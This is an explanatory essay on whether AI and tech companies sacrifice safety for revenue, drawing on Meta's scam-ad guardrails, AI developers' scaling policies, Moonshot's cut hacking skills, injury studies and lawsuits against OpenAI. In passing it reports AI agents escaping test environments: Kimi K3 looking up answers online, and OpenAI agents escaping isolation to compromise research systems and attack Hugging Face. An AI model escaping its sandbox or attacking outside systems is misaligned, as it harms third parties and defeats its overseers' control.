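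Another commenter pointed out that leading companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable. If a company writes 10 safety papers and 90 capability papers, and publishes all the safety papers but only 10 of the others, safety will appear to be half of its research. Publishing even fewer capability papers would raise the apparent share further. OpenAI's upward trend may reflect more safety research, less openness about capabilities, or both. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which biases its share downward.

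The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year. If three of the six in one year are about safety, the uncertainty range for the underlying share runs from about 12% to 88%. Rounding also distorts the count, because ten papers that each have a 40% chance of being about safety count as no safety papers. Finke gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project, and calls this the biggest fault of the analysis.

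Finke recommends the AI Safety Index as a much better comparison. The index, produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. Those practices may matter more than safety budgets, but a grade can't be converted into a share of spending.

### Should companies have to spend a minimum share?

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. A company that, like Anthropic, puts 6% toward safety would have to raise its safety research from 6 units to 47, nearly eight times as much, to reach a third while keeping its 94 units of other research. If it couldn't get more chips, it would have to cut the other research by 29%.

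A minimum share of resources for safety would protect safety teams from the quarterly bargaining that Superalignment lost. If every company had to meet it, none would fall behind a rival by complying. Anthropic's post also discussed reserving computing power for safety, according to EconoTimes.

One objection is that the right amount depends on how dangerous a company's models are. A third of research computing would have cost MiniMax about $47 million over nine months of 2025 and Anthropic about $1.4 billion over the year. That share may be more than a company well behind the frontier can use sensibly, but too little for one whose models could help build weapons.

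A minimum would also turn the share into a target, which would make it a less reliable measure of safety work (Goodhart's law). The easiest way to comply is to relabel mixed projects as safety. In the example at the start, with 5 units of pure safety research and 15 of mixed work, a company can go from 5% to 20% without changing how it uses its chips. It could also run large, pointless experiments to fill the quota. Dean and Larsen warn that this kind of gaming can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

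In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers where the extra computing power should come from. As in Gan's earlier model, a lab divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, but here a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe without costing customers too much. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but makes customers wait longer for better models. Taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

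In Gan's baseline, shifting chips to safety only from those serving customers, and shifting more of them early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. If the assumed starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

Gan also tested rules that fix safety's share in advance, as Bengio and colleagues propose. There is little downside to committing to a share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, unless the safety work also advances capability. That exception covers the mixed projects, so a sensible minimum share would need a clear definition of safety work, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to give.

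### Has the share changed as revenue has grown?

Anthropic's 6% covers a single week, so it can't show how safety's share changes as revenue grows. Finke's trends cover several years in which both companies' revenue grew very quickly, and the two trends move in opposite directions. If they were reliable, they would be evidence against a simple rule that higher revenue lowers safety's share, but they probably reflect publishing habits more than spending.

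Even a reliable series of shares would leave room for argument, since safety can get a falling share of a growing total without losing a single researcher. To find out whether profitable improvements draw resources away from safety, outsiders would need several things from each company, every quarter and under definitions that don't change:

- the computing power and staff that went to safety, in absolute amounts as well as shares
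- mixed projects as a separate category, so that readers can apply their own rule
- separate figures for product safety, misuse, alignment research and evaluation
- what safety teams and product teams each requested, and what they received
- what the company's tested changes earned

The requests are the most informative item. Suppose a company usually grants product and safety teams 80% of the chips they ask for. If, in the quarter after a run of profitable product changes, product teams still get 80% but safety teams get 50%, the profitable improvements are a likely reason. Teams that expected their requests to be published would soon learn to ask for more than they need, so records from before anyone expected publication would be the most trustworthy.

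Dean and Larsen's proposal would supply much of the information on how companies use their computing power. Each company would log every job its chips run, classify the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the research it had classified as having little effect on capability, and an outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures initially in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports, where a false statement carries real liability.

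They estimate that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. That is accurate enough to check a slowdown in which capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, as in their example. But such auditing may be too crude to track safety research that takes only 4%. If the error is 6 percentage points of total computing power, an auditor could not tell whether safety research had doubled or disappeared.

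Auditors would also need permission to publish what they find. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A quarterly total for safety research would help competitors much less than technical details would. Figures on what each tested change earned are more sensitive. A company might show them to an auditor only if the auditor agreed to publish just whether safety teams lost chips when those earnings rose.

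## What do firms do when a safety measure costs them revenue or speed?

Safety teams' requests for chips and staff rarely become public, but a few decisions about safety measures have, along with some idea of the revenue or speed the firm stood to lose. The most precise figures come from Meta's advertising business. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reviewed internal documents written over about four years by Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. Their reports from November and December 2025 won a Pulitzer Prize and appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

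### Meta's limit on lost revenue

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud each day, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

In the first half of 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a February document. Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and explained that the team had "specific revenue guardrails".

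A revenue guardrail limits how much revenue a safety or enforcement team's actions may cost. It is the reverse of an ordinary guardrail metric, because it protects the company's income from measures that help users.

How strict the limit was depends on how Meta counted lost revenue. It earned about $3.5 billion every six months from higher-risk scam ads. If Meta counted the full price of each blocked ad as lost, the team could remove less than 4% of them before reaching $135 million, and fewer still if it blocked some honest ads by mistake. But Meta sells its ad space by auction, so when it blocks a scam ad, another advertiser gets the space. If that advertiser pays 90% as much, Meta loses a tenth of the price, and the team could remove 39% of the scam ads before reaching the limit.

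Meta's other targets suggest that the limit was looser than it looks. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, or nearly 19 times the limit. Meta could reach that target only if honest advertisers replaced much of the lost revenue, other teams made much of the cut, or the company was willing to exceed the limit.

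Meta also banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If 20 advertisers each had a 94% chance of being fraudulent, about 19 of them would be fraudsters, and Meta would ban none of them. This rule makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business does as much damage as letting 19 fraudsters continue, or if the company wants to keep the fraudsters' money.

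Advertisers below the threshold had to pay more to win an auction if Meta suspected them of fraud. This "penalty bid" made scams less profitable and let Meta earn more from the scam ads it still sold. According to spokesman Andy Stone, tests showed that scam reports fell, but total ad revenue also fell slightly.

In the documents, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, which is about seven weeks of its revenue from higher-risk scam ads. According to a November 2024 document, six months of revenue from the legally riskiest ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document records that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more carefully.

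Stone denied that this was company policy. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the 10.1% was a "rough and overly-inclusive" estimate that counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. These replies are good reasons to treat the $16 billion as too high, but they cast less doubt on the guardrail, because the manager's message shows that staff were expected to work within it.

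### The team that cut scam ads from China

Meta earned $18.4 billion in ad revenue from China in 2024 and calculated that about 19% of it came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year. At 2024 revenue, that reduction would cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year, or more than 1% of its worldwide revenue, if no other advertisers took the space.

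Meta then asked the team to pause its work. According to a document from late 2024, the reason was an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China.

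In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled many of the accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, a tenth of the total, but first wanted to check that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the numbers weren't final and that the company eventually removed many dozens of accounts.

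### How much does an ad platform tell us about AI developers?

Meta can lose far more revenue by removing fraudsters than a company selling access to a chatbot would, because some of the fraudsters are large customers. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write scam messages may pay $20 a month or nothing, so an AI company loses almost no revenue by closing the account.

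AI companies lose more by blocking honest customers than by blocking dangerous ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants help with a weapon, and a filter catches all of these users but also blocks one honest user in 1,000. The company turns away about ten honest users for every dangerous one. It also pays for the computing power to run the filter, whether or not it catches anyone. An AI company therefore has a weaker reason than Meta to tolerate users it knows are dangerous, but a similar reason to set a high threshold for blocking anyone.

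According to the Meta documents, around the start of 2023 the company was putting so many resources into virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to restrict their use of its computers and just "keep the lights on". It was also laying off staff, including everyone on a team that handled complaints from brands. This is unusually clear evidence that AI work can take computing power from safety work at a company that develops AI models. But the safety work concerned scams, and the resources went to large new projects rather than a series of small, profitable improvements. The layoffs also suggest that Meta's budget was tight, which is when the fixed-budget theory predicts that one kind of work will displace another. Stone said Meta has since greatly expanded its staff working on scam ads.

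### Promises that depend on what rivals do

AI developers have left no comparable trail of leaked figures, but they have published rules about when competition may change their safety measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. When it revised the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first

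- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The argument for it is that once criminals can get a dangerous tool from one company, they gain little from a second. If one careless company's model creates a 10% annual chance of disaster, a second careless model might raise this to only 11%, because most people who would misuse it already have the first. The second company can then say that removing its safeguards adds just one percentage point of risk.

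The first company can then make the same argument. With two careless models available, restoring the safeguards on either one would lower the risk only from 11% to 10%, so neither company seems responsible for much of it. If both restored them, the risk in this example would fall to zero. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents the two from repeatedly undercutting each other. But it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful competitor's, and OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for doing so are met.

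Anthropic previously promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this promise on February 24 with two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other contains more ambitious measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take but will not promise to take alone.

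Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, keeps this division on the grounds that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

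Anthropic still promises to delay its models in some situations. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or that are doubling the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
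| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor that is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to it. Its firm promises therefore cover the situations where it would lose least from a delay. A company far ahead can wait without being overtaken, and a company whose rivals are equally careful loses little by matching their caution. In race models, the danger is greatest when rivals are nearly level, which is where Anthropic has kept its freedom to go ahead.

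Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The Wall Street Journal said in a headline that the company had dialed back its commitments, and the newspaper blamed competitive pressure. Mowshowitz called this an oversimplification that "doesn't seem wrong".

Looser rules do not always mean less safety. The first version of the policy, from 2023, required comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic extended the interval to six months in 2024 because the old schedule had led teams to run frequent tests instead of thorough ones. In 2026 it also added requirements to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". The roadmap is meant to help with work that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive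 and commercial priorities". Anthropic thereby admits, unusually directly for a company's own rules, that such work would otherwise have trouble getting staff and resources.

### Safety measures that AI companies paid for

The clearest measured sacrifice comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the simulated environments where it practiced, but kept general programming. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

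| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so the released model was still much better at hacking than K3. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The cuts kept the model from beating DeepSeek's on this test. Under Moonshot's standard, a stronger open model from a rival would let Moonshot release a stronger one too.

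The cuts probably cost Moonshot little money. Far more customers pay for programming than for breaking into computers, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a leading test of programming agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had other reasons for caution. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to look up answers online, and the week before the release, China had proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools. Moonshot also had to make any cuts before the release, because an open-weight model can't be withdrawn afterward.

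Anthropic postponed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), which cites the company's prospectus.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates of demand give a rough idea of what such a delay could cost. Capability usually improves by about one unit a year, so a month's delay leaves a company about 0.08 units behind where it would have been. A company with 20% of the market, whose main rivals have 70%, would lose about 15% of its usage for as long as it stayed behind. At Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter, this would be about $850 million a month. The true figure is probably lower, because large businesses switch models less readily than the developers in Zhang and colleagues' data, and Anthropic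 may have made up some of the time before release. Even a fifth of that would exceed Meta's $135 million limit for half a year.

This delay also protected Anthropic's business, because a thief who copied the weights could not only misuse the model but also sell access to it or help a competitor catch up. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for other people's safety than, for example, a delay to study whether the model deceives its users.

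Anthropic gave up business more clearly in its dispute with the US government. It refused terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but an appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation and lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections. Anthropic may also have gained customers who admired its refusal, so the net cost is unknown.

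The company also runs filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but exempts trusted users who need such information for their work. The prospectus warns that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. That warning is weak evidence by itself, since companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The month's delay is stronger evidence because it is specific, and Anthropic could face legal trouble if it were false.

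Anthropic will give up only so much for safety. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

The evidence on Meta and the AI developers also differs in who selected it. Reporters chose the Meta documents because they were damaging, while Moonshot and Anthropic chose which of their own sacrifices to announce. Meta and Anthropic might look more alike if someone leaked Anthropic's internal messages or if Meta published the safety decisions it was proudest of.

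### Injuries at companies that just meet their earnings forecasts

This kind of selection is less of a problem in research on workplace injuries, because US regulators collected the data from thousands of workplaces. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied whether companies neglect safety when they are close to a financial target. Investors punish companies for missing analysts' forecasts even slightly. For example, eBay's shares fell 22% when its quarterly earnings were a penny below the forecast.

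Caskey and Ozel could not observe how much pressure managers felt, so they inferred it from earnings results. Companies that meet a forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share are more likely than others to have made a special effort to meet it. The study compared injuries at these companies with injuries at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. It covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with more than 35,000 yearly observations of individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

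In the typical workplace of a company that only just met its earnings forecast, 4.24 of every 100 employees were injured in a year, compared with 3.69 at other companies. After adjusting for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher in the first group. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12% in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). At a company with 10,000 employees and an injury rate of 3.69 per 100, a 12% increase would mean about 44 more injuries a year.

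Employees at these companies seem to have worked harder while the companies spent less. Injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, a broad category that includes safety training and oversight. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so the study can't show that they cut it. Companies also weren't randomly assigned to earnings pressure, so other problems could explain the injuries. A struggling company, for example, might have both thin profits and old, dangerous machines. But some companies narrowly met their forecasts by luck, and including them would make the effect of pressure look smaller than it is.

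The study comes closer than any of the AI cases to testing whether a small financial gain can lead a company to neglect safety. The gain was a penny or two a share, and the harm was modest but measurable. AI companies may respond differently, because their investors currently care more about growth than quarterly profit. But a listed AI company would have forecasts to meet and could easily improve a quarter's results by delaying safety hires or releasing a model two weeks early.

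### Cost, visibility and who decides

The size of the cost explains some of these decisions. Moonshot removed a skill that few of its customers were paying for, while Meta disbanded a team whose success threatened more than 1% of its revenue. But Anthropic's delay may have cost it several times Meta's guardrail, so companies don't simply accept small costs and reject large ones. How easily a company can measure the cost may also matter. Meta could look up what a blocked advertiser had been spending, but Anthropic had no way to look up what a month's delay would cost, which may have made the delay easier to accept.

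Meta's response to scams on its platforms depended more on whether the harm was visible to someone who could penalize the company than on whether Meta itself could see it. Its safety staff estimated in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. In 2022, the company concentrated on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams upset public figures and advertisers. In 2024, it chose to concentrate on countries where it expected regulators to act soon.

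Caskey and Ozel found the same pattern in injuries. Pressure to meet a forecast had less effect in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, especially where unions and internal oversight were weak. Analysts can thus both create pressure to cut corners and notice when a company does. They can notice changes in injuries because employers have to record them, but they would find it much harder to notice that an AI company had shortened its tests for deception.

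The cases also differ in who had the final say. At Meta, the enforcement team had a revenue limit and checked its plans with colleagues responsible for growth. OpenAI's testers could object to the flattering version of ChatGPT but could not stop it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, must also approve the decision.

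That extra approval applies to the very argument that competition tempts a firm to make. How well it protects depends on the people who hold the power. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust's members seem better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. The board can also change the policy itself after consulting the trust, as it did in February 2026. Outside reviewers will examine the risk reports for Anthropic's most capable models if the public versions leave out important information. They may publish their criticism, but they can't stop a release.

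## When does safety work pay for itself?

Some safety work earns a company more than it costs, so nobody has to give anything up for it. A company that cares only about money will still pay for a safety measure if

c < g + Δp × L

The measure costs c, which includes any revenue the company loses by waiting, and brings in g in extra revenue from customers who want it. It lowers the chance of an incident by Δp, and an incident would cost the company L. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that it raises L.

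Zhang and colleagues' estimates of demand imply that falling a month behind would cost a company of Anthropic's size about $850 million for each month it stayed behind. Suppose extra testing puts the company a month behind, it catches up after one month, and the testing lowers the chance of a serious incident by 5 percentage points. If no customer pays more for the testing, the delay pays for itself only if an incident would cost the company over $17 billion, as much as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A $5 million test that lowers the chance by 1 point pays for itself if an incident would cost more than $500 million.

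Growth raises L. Losing 1% of its revenue to an incident would have cost Anthropic $14 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $170 million a year later. A test for sycophancy costs about the same to develop however many customers a company has, so more tests become worth paying for as revenue rises. This is a good reason to think profitable small improvements could help safety, because they bring in money and give the company more to lose. The argument applies much less to delays, because the cost of waiting a month also rises with revenue. We should therefore expect a fast-growing company to buy more tests but be no more willing to delay.

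### Who would pay for each kind of safety work?

Customers have the clearest reason to pay for product safety. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage, because unreliability keeps businesses from using AI for their most important work. But customers pay only for the safety they want, and many like models that flatter them.

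Safeguards against misuse mostly protect people other than the AI company's customers. A law firm gains little when its AI supplier's filter stops a fraudster from using the same model, and it loses something if the filter blocks one of the firm's own requests. The AI company pays for the filter mainly to avoid lawsuits, government bans and bad publicity.

AI companies are themselves major users of alignment research. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. According to Nolan, the company warns in its prospectus that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. OpenAI already suffered such damage in July 2026, when models it was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of its research systems. A company that relies on AI agents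 therefore has a self-interested reason to keep them under control. It has less reason to fund research on dangers that may appear only in much more capable models, since it pays now and may never see a benefit.

Evaluation pays for itself when it catches a fault that would have forced the company to withdraw a product. Outside evaluation can also reassure buyers, regulators and insurers. But when a test finds a danger customers wouldn't have noticed, the company loses a launch and earns nothing in return, and the company usually decides which tests to run.

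### Do customers pay for safer models?

Anthropic told investors that its focus on safety may attract businesses, and that a safety failure could therefore hurt its revenue disproportionately. If so, safety is part of what it sells. But this is the company's own view of its customers, and it appears in a document meant to sell shares.

Purchasing data are consistent with the claim but don't confirm it. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. Ramp's data don't show why businesses chose Anthropic, and many may simply have wanted the best model for programming.

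The same article describes customers who worry about price. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, said the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some open models were just as good. Such customers might pay something for safety, but they are unlikely to pay much for a difference they can't see.

The July incident offers a rough test of whether customers leave after a safety failure. OpenAI's revenue stalled that autumn, but people familiar with the company mostly blamed a disappointing new model. A better test would compare how OpenAI's and its rivals' shares of use on a marketplace such as OpenRouter changed between the days just before the incident and the days just after. Even this might miss a modest loss of customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model can lose about 5% of its use by falling a week behind in capability,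 so a rival's release in the same month could hide an equally large drop caused by lost trust. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind, and no good survey of how much businesses would pay for safer models.

Economic theory suggests that demand depends on what buyers can observe. In the research Trout reviews, companies tend to take fewer precautions when customers are less able to judge a product's safety. A good reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as competition increases. Certification by an outside firm can also help, especially if that firm loses money when it is wrong. Business customers already expect AI developers to carry ordinary liability and cyber insurance before they will sign a contract, so at least some check for protection. But an insurance certificate shows only that someone will pay for certain losses, not that the model is safe.

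### What can longer experiments detect?

A company may also underestimate the value of safety because its experiments end too soon. Google found this problem in its ad experiments. When a search engine shows more ads, its revenue rises at once, but users who keep seeing poor ads gradually learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness". They call the opposite effect, when good ads make people more willing to click, "ads sightedness".

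Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, summarize how they measured such changes. An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects, since the treatment group sees different ads and its habits also change. The researchers separated them in two ways:

- After showing one group more ads for a long time, they showed both groups the same pages. Any difference in how often people clicked then had to come from what they had learned.
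- While the experiment was still running, they also gave the treatment to a fresh group of users each day, for that day only. The fresh users saw the same ads as the long-term group but had had no time to adjust, so the difference between the two was again the effect of learning.

Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% in the first week, but after some months users click 8% less on any given ad. Revenue is then 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966 times what it was, a loss of 3.4%, although a firm relying on a two-week test would have seen a gain and adopted the change.

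The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that ads blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had seen and clicked. The researchers built a model to predict the long-term effect from early measurements, so that Google would not have to wait months for each decision. Google gave ad quality more weight in its auctions and cut the number of ads in mobile search by half. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post named after the paper, explains that fewer ads made less money at first but more in the long run.

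Other companies have also found slow effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, reports that when Pandora, a music service, varied its number of ads, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. If an effect starts at zero and closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to its limit each week, doubling between month 2 and month 12 means that a two-week test would show only about 14% of the full effect. Longer tests can also favor changes that benefit users. When YouTube recommended a wider variety of videos in a test lasting more than four months, the increase in daily viewers grew over time.

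A chatbot company could copy Google's first method directly by giving one group a more flattering model for three months, then giving everyone the same model and comparing how often people in each group come back, cancel or accept a wrong answer without checking it. Because people usually log in to chatbots, the company can follow the same person for months. It can also run the test without exposing extra people to a suspect change, by withholding the change from a small group while everyone else gets it. Facebook has long kept such a group, and Collis used it in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* as a nine-year experiment on how ads affect users' welfare.

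The largest companies have enough users to run such an experiment. If OpenAI put 1% of ChatGPT's billion weekly users in the holdout group and compared them with 10 million others, it could detect a 5% relative change in a harm that affects 0.07% of users. It would still need to recognize the harm, perhaps from conversations or surveys. Surveys might miss people who had stopped using the chatbot, and those people might be the ones it had hurt most.

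The larger obstacle is that the harm Google caused reduced its own clicks, whereas dependence on a chatbot may keep people subscribing for years. A longer test could therefore make the harmful version look even better. It also wouldn't help people who never use the product.

The review also found that practitioners usually judge a short-term metric by whether it leads to the same decision as a long-term one, rather than whether it gets the size of the effect right. This standard is reasonable for most product changes, but a metric that agrees with the long-term result 95% of the time could still be wrong mainly about changes that please people and harm them later.

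### How does the law put a price on harm to others?

Fines and damages can make a company pay for harm to outsiders. California's suit against OpenAI is the largest current attempt to hold a developer liable for AI agents that act against its wishes. It concerns the same July incident, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for around two and a half days. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California wants OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

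The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $400,000, which OpenAI earns in less than five minutes. If a court instead found that OpenAI had misled ten million Californians about its safety and counted each person as a violation, the total would be $50 billion, or a year's revenue.

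A better-known weakness of making a company give up its profits is that the company isn't always caught. If it saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard and repays the money only when caught, it still comes out ahead on average. To remove the incentive, a court has to award the gain divided by the chance of being caught. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. If a company expected to pay for only about a third of its failures, the penalty for each one it paid for would have to be about three times the gain.

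*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri's reply that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. That argument would carry more weight in a negligence case, where courts often compare a company's precautions with those of its industry, so a careless company can meet the standard if the whole industry is careless.

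California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). What companies tell investors may help future plaintiffs make the same case. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Such warnings protect a company against claims that it misled investors, but they also show that it knew of the danger.

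Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, is broader. It accuses OpenAI of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and ignoring experts' warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*. These are allegations, but a court with access to internal records may examine whether profit displaced safety. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also sued Altman personally, which may influence executives more than a fine their company can easily afford. The state's claims include strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful.

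Lawsuits over individual deaths can lead AI firms to make changes before any verdict. In September 2025, after a suit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). A family can sue over a death because it knows who was hurt and has the conversation as evidence, but someone who loses savings to an AI-written scam usually doesn't know which model the scammer used.

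According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has formally demanded information from Anthropic. Laws against deception make false safety claims riskier, so customers have more reason to believe companies' claims. But these laws also give companies a reason to promise less, because a company takes no legal risk by never promising to pause.

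Sellers also notes that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance didn't fully cover. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and perhaps seven times what the company spent on computing power for safety research in a quarter. The law can therefore make an AI company pay a lot for harming outsiders when those outsiders can identify themselves, point to a clear right and sue as a group.

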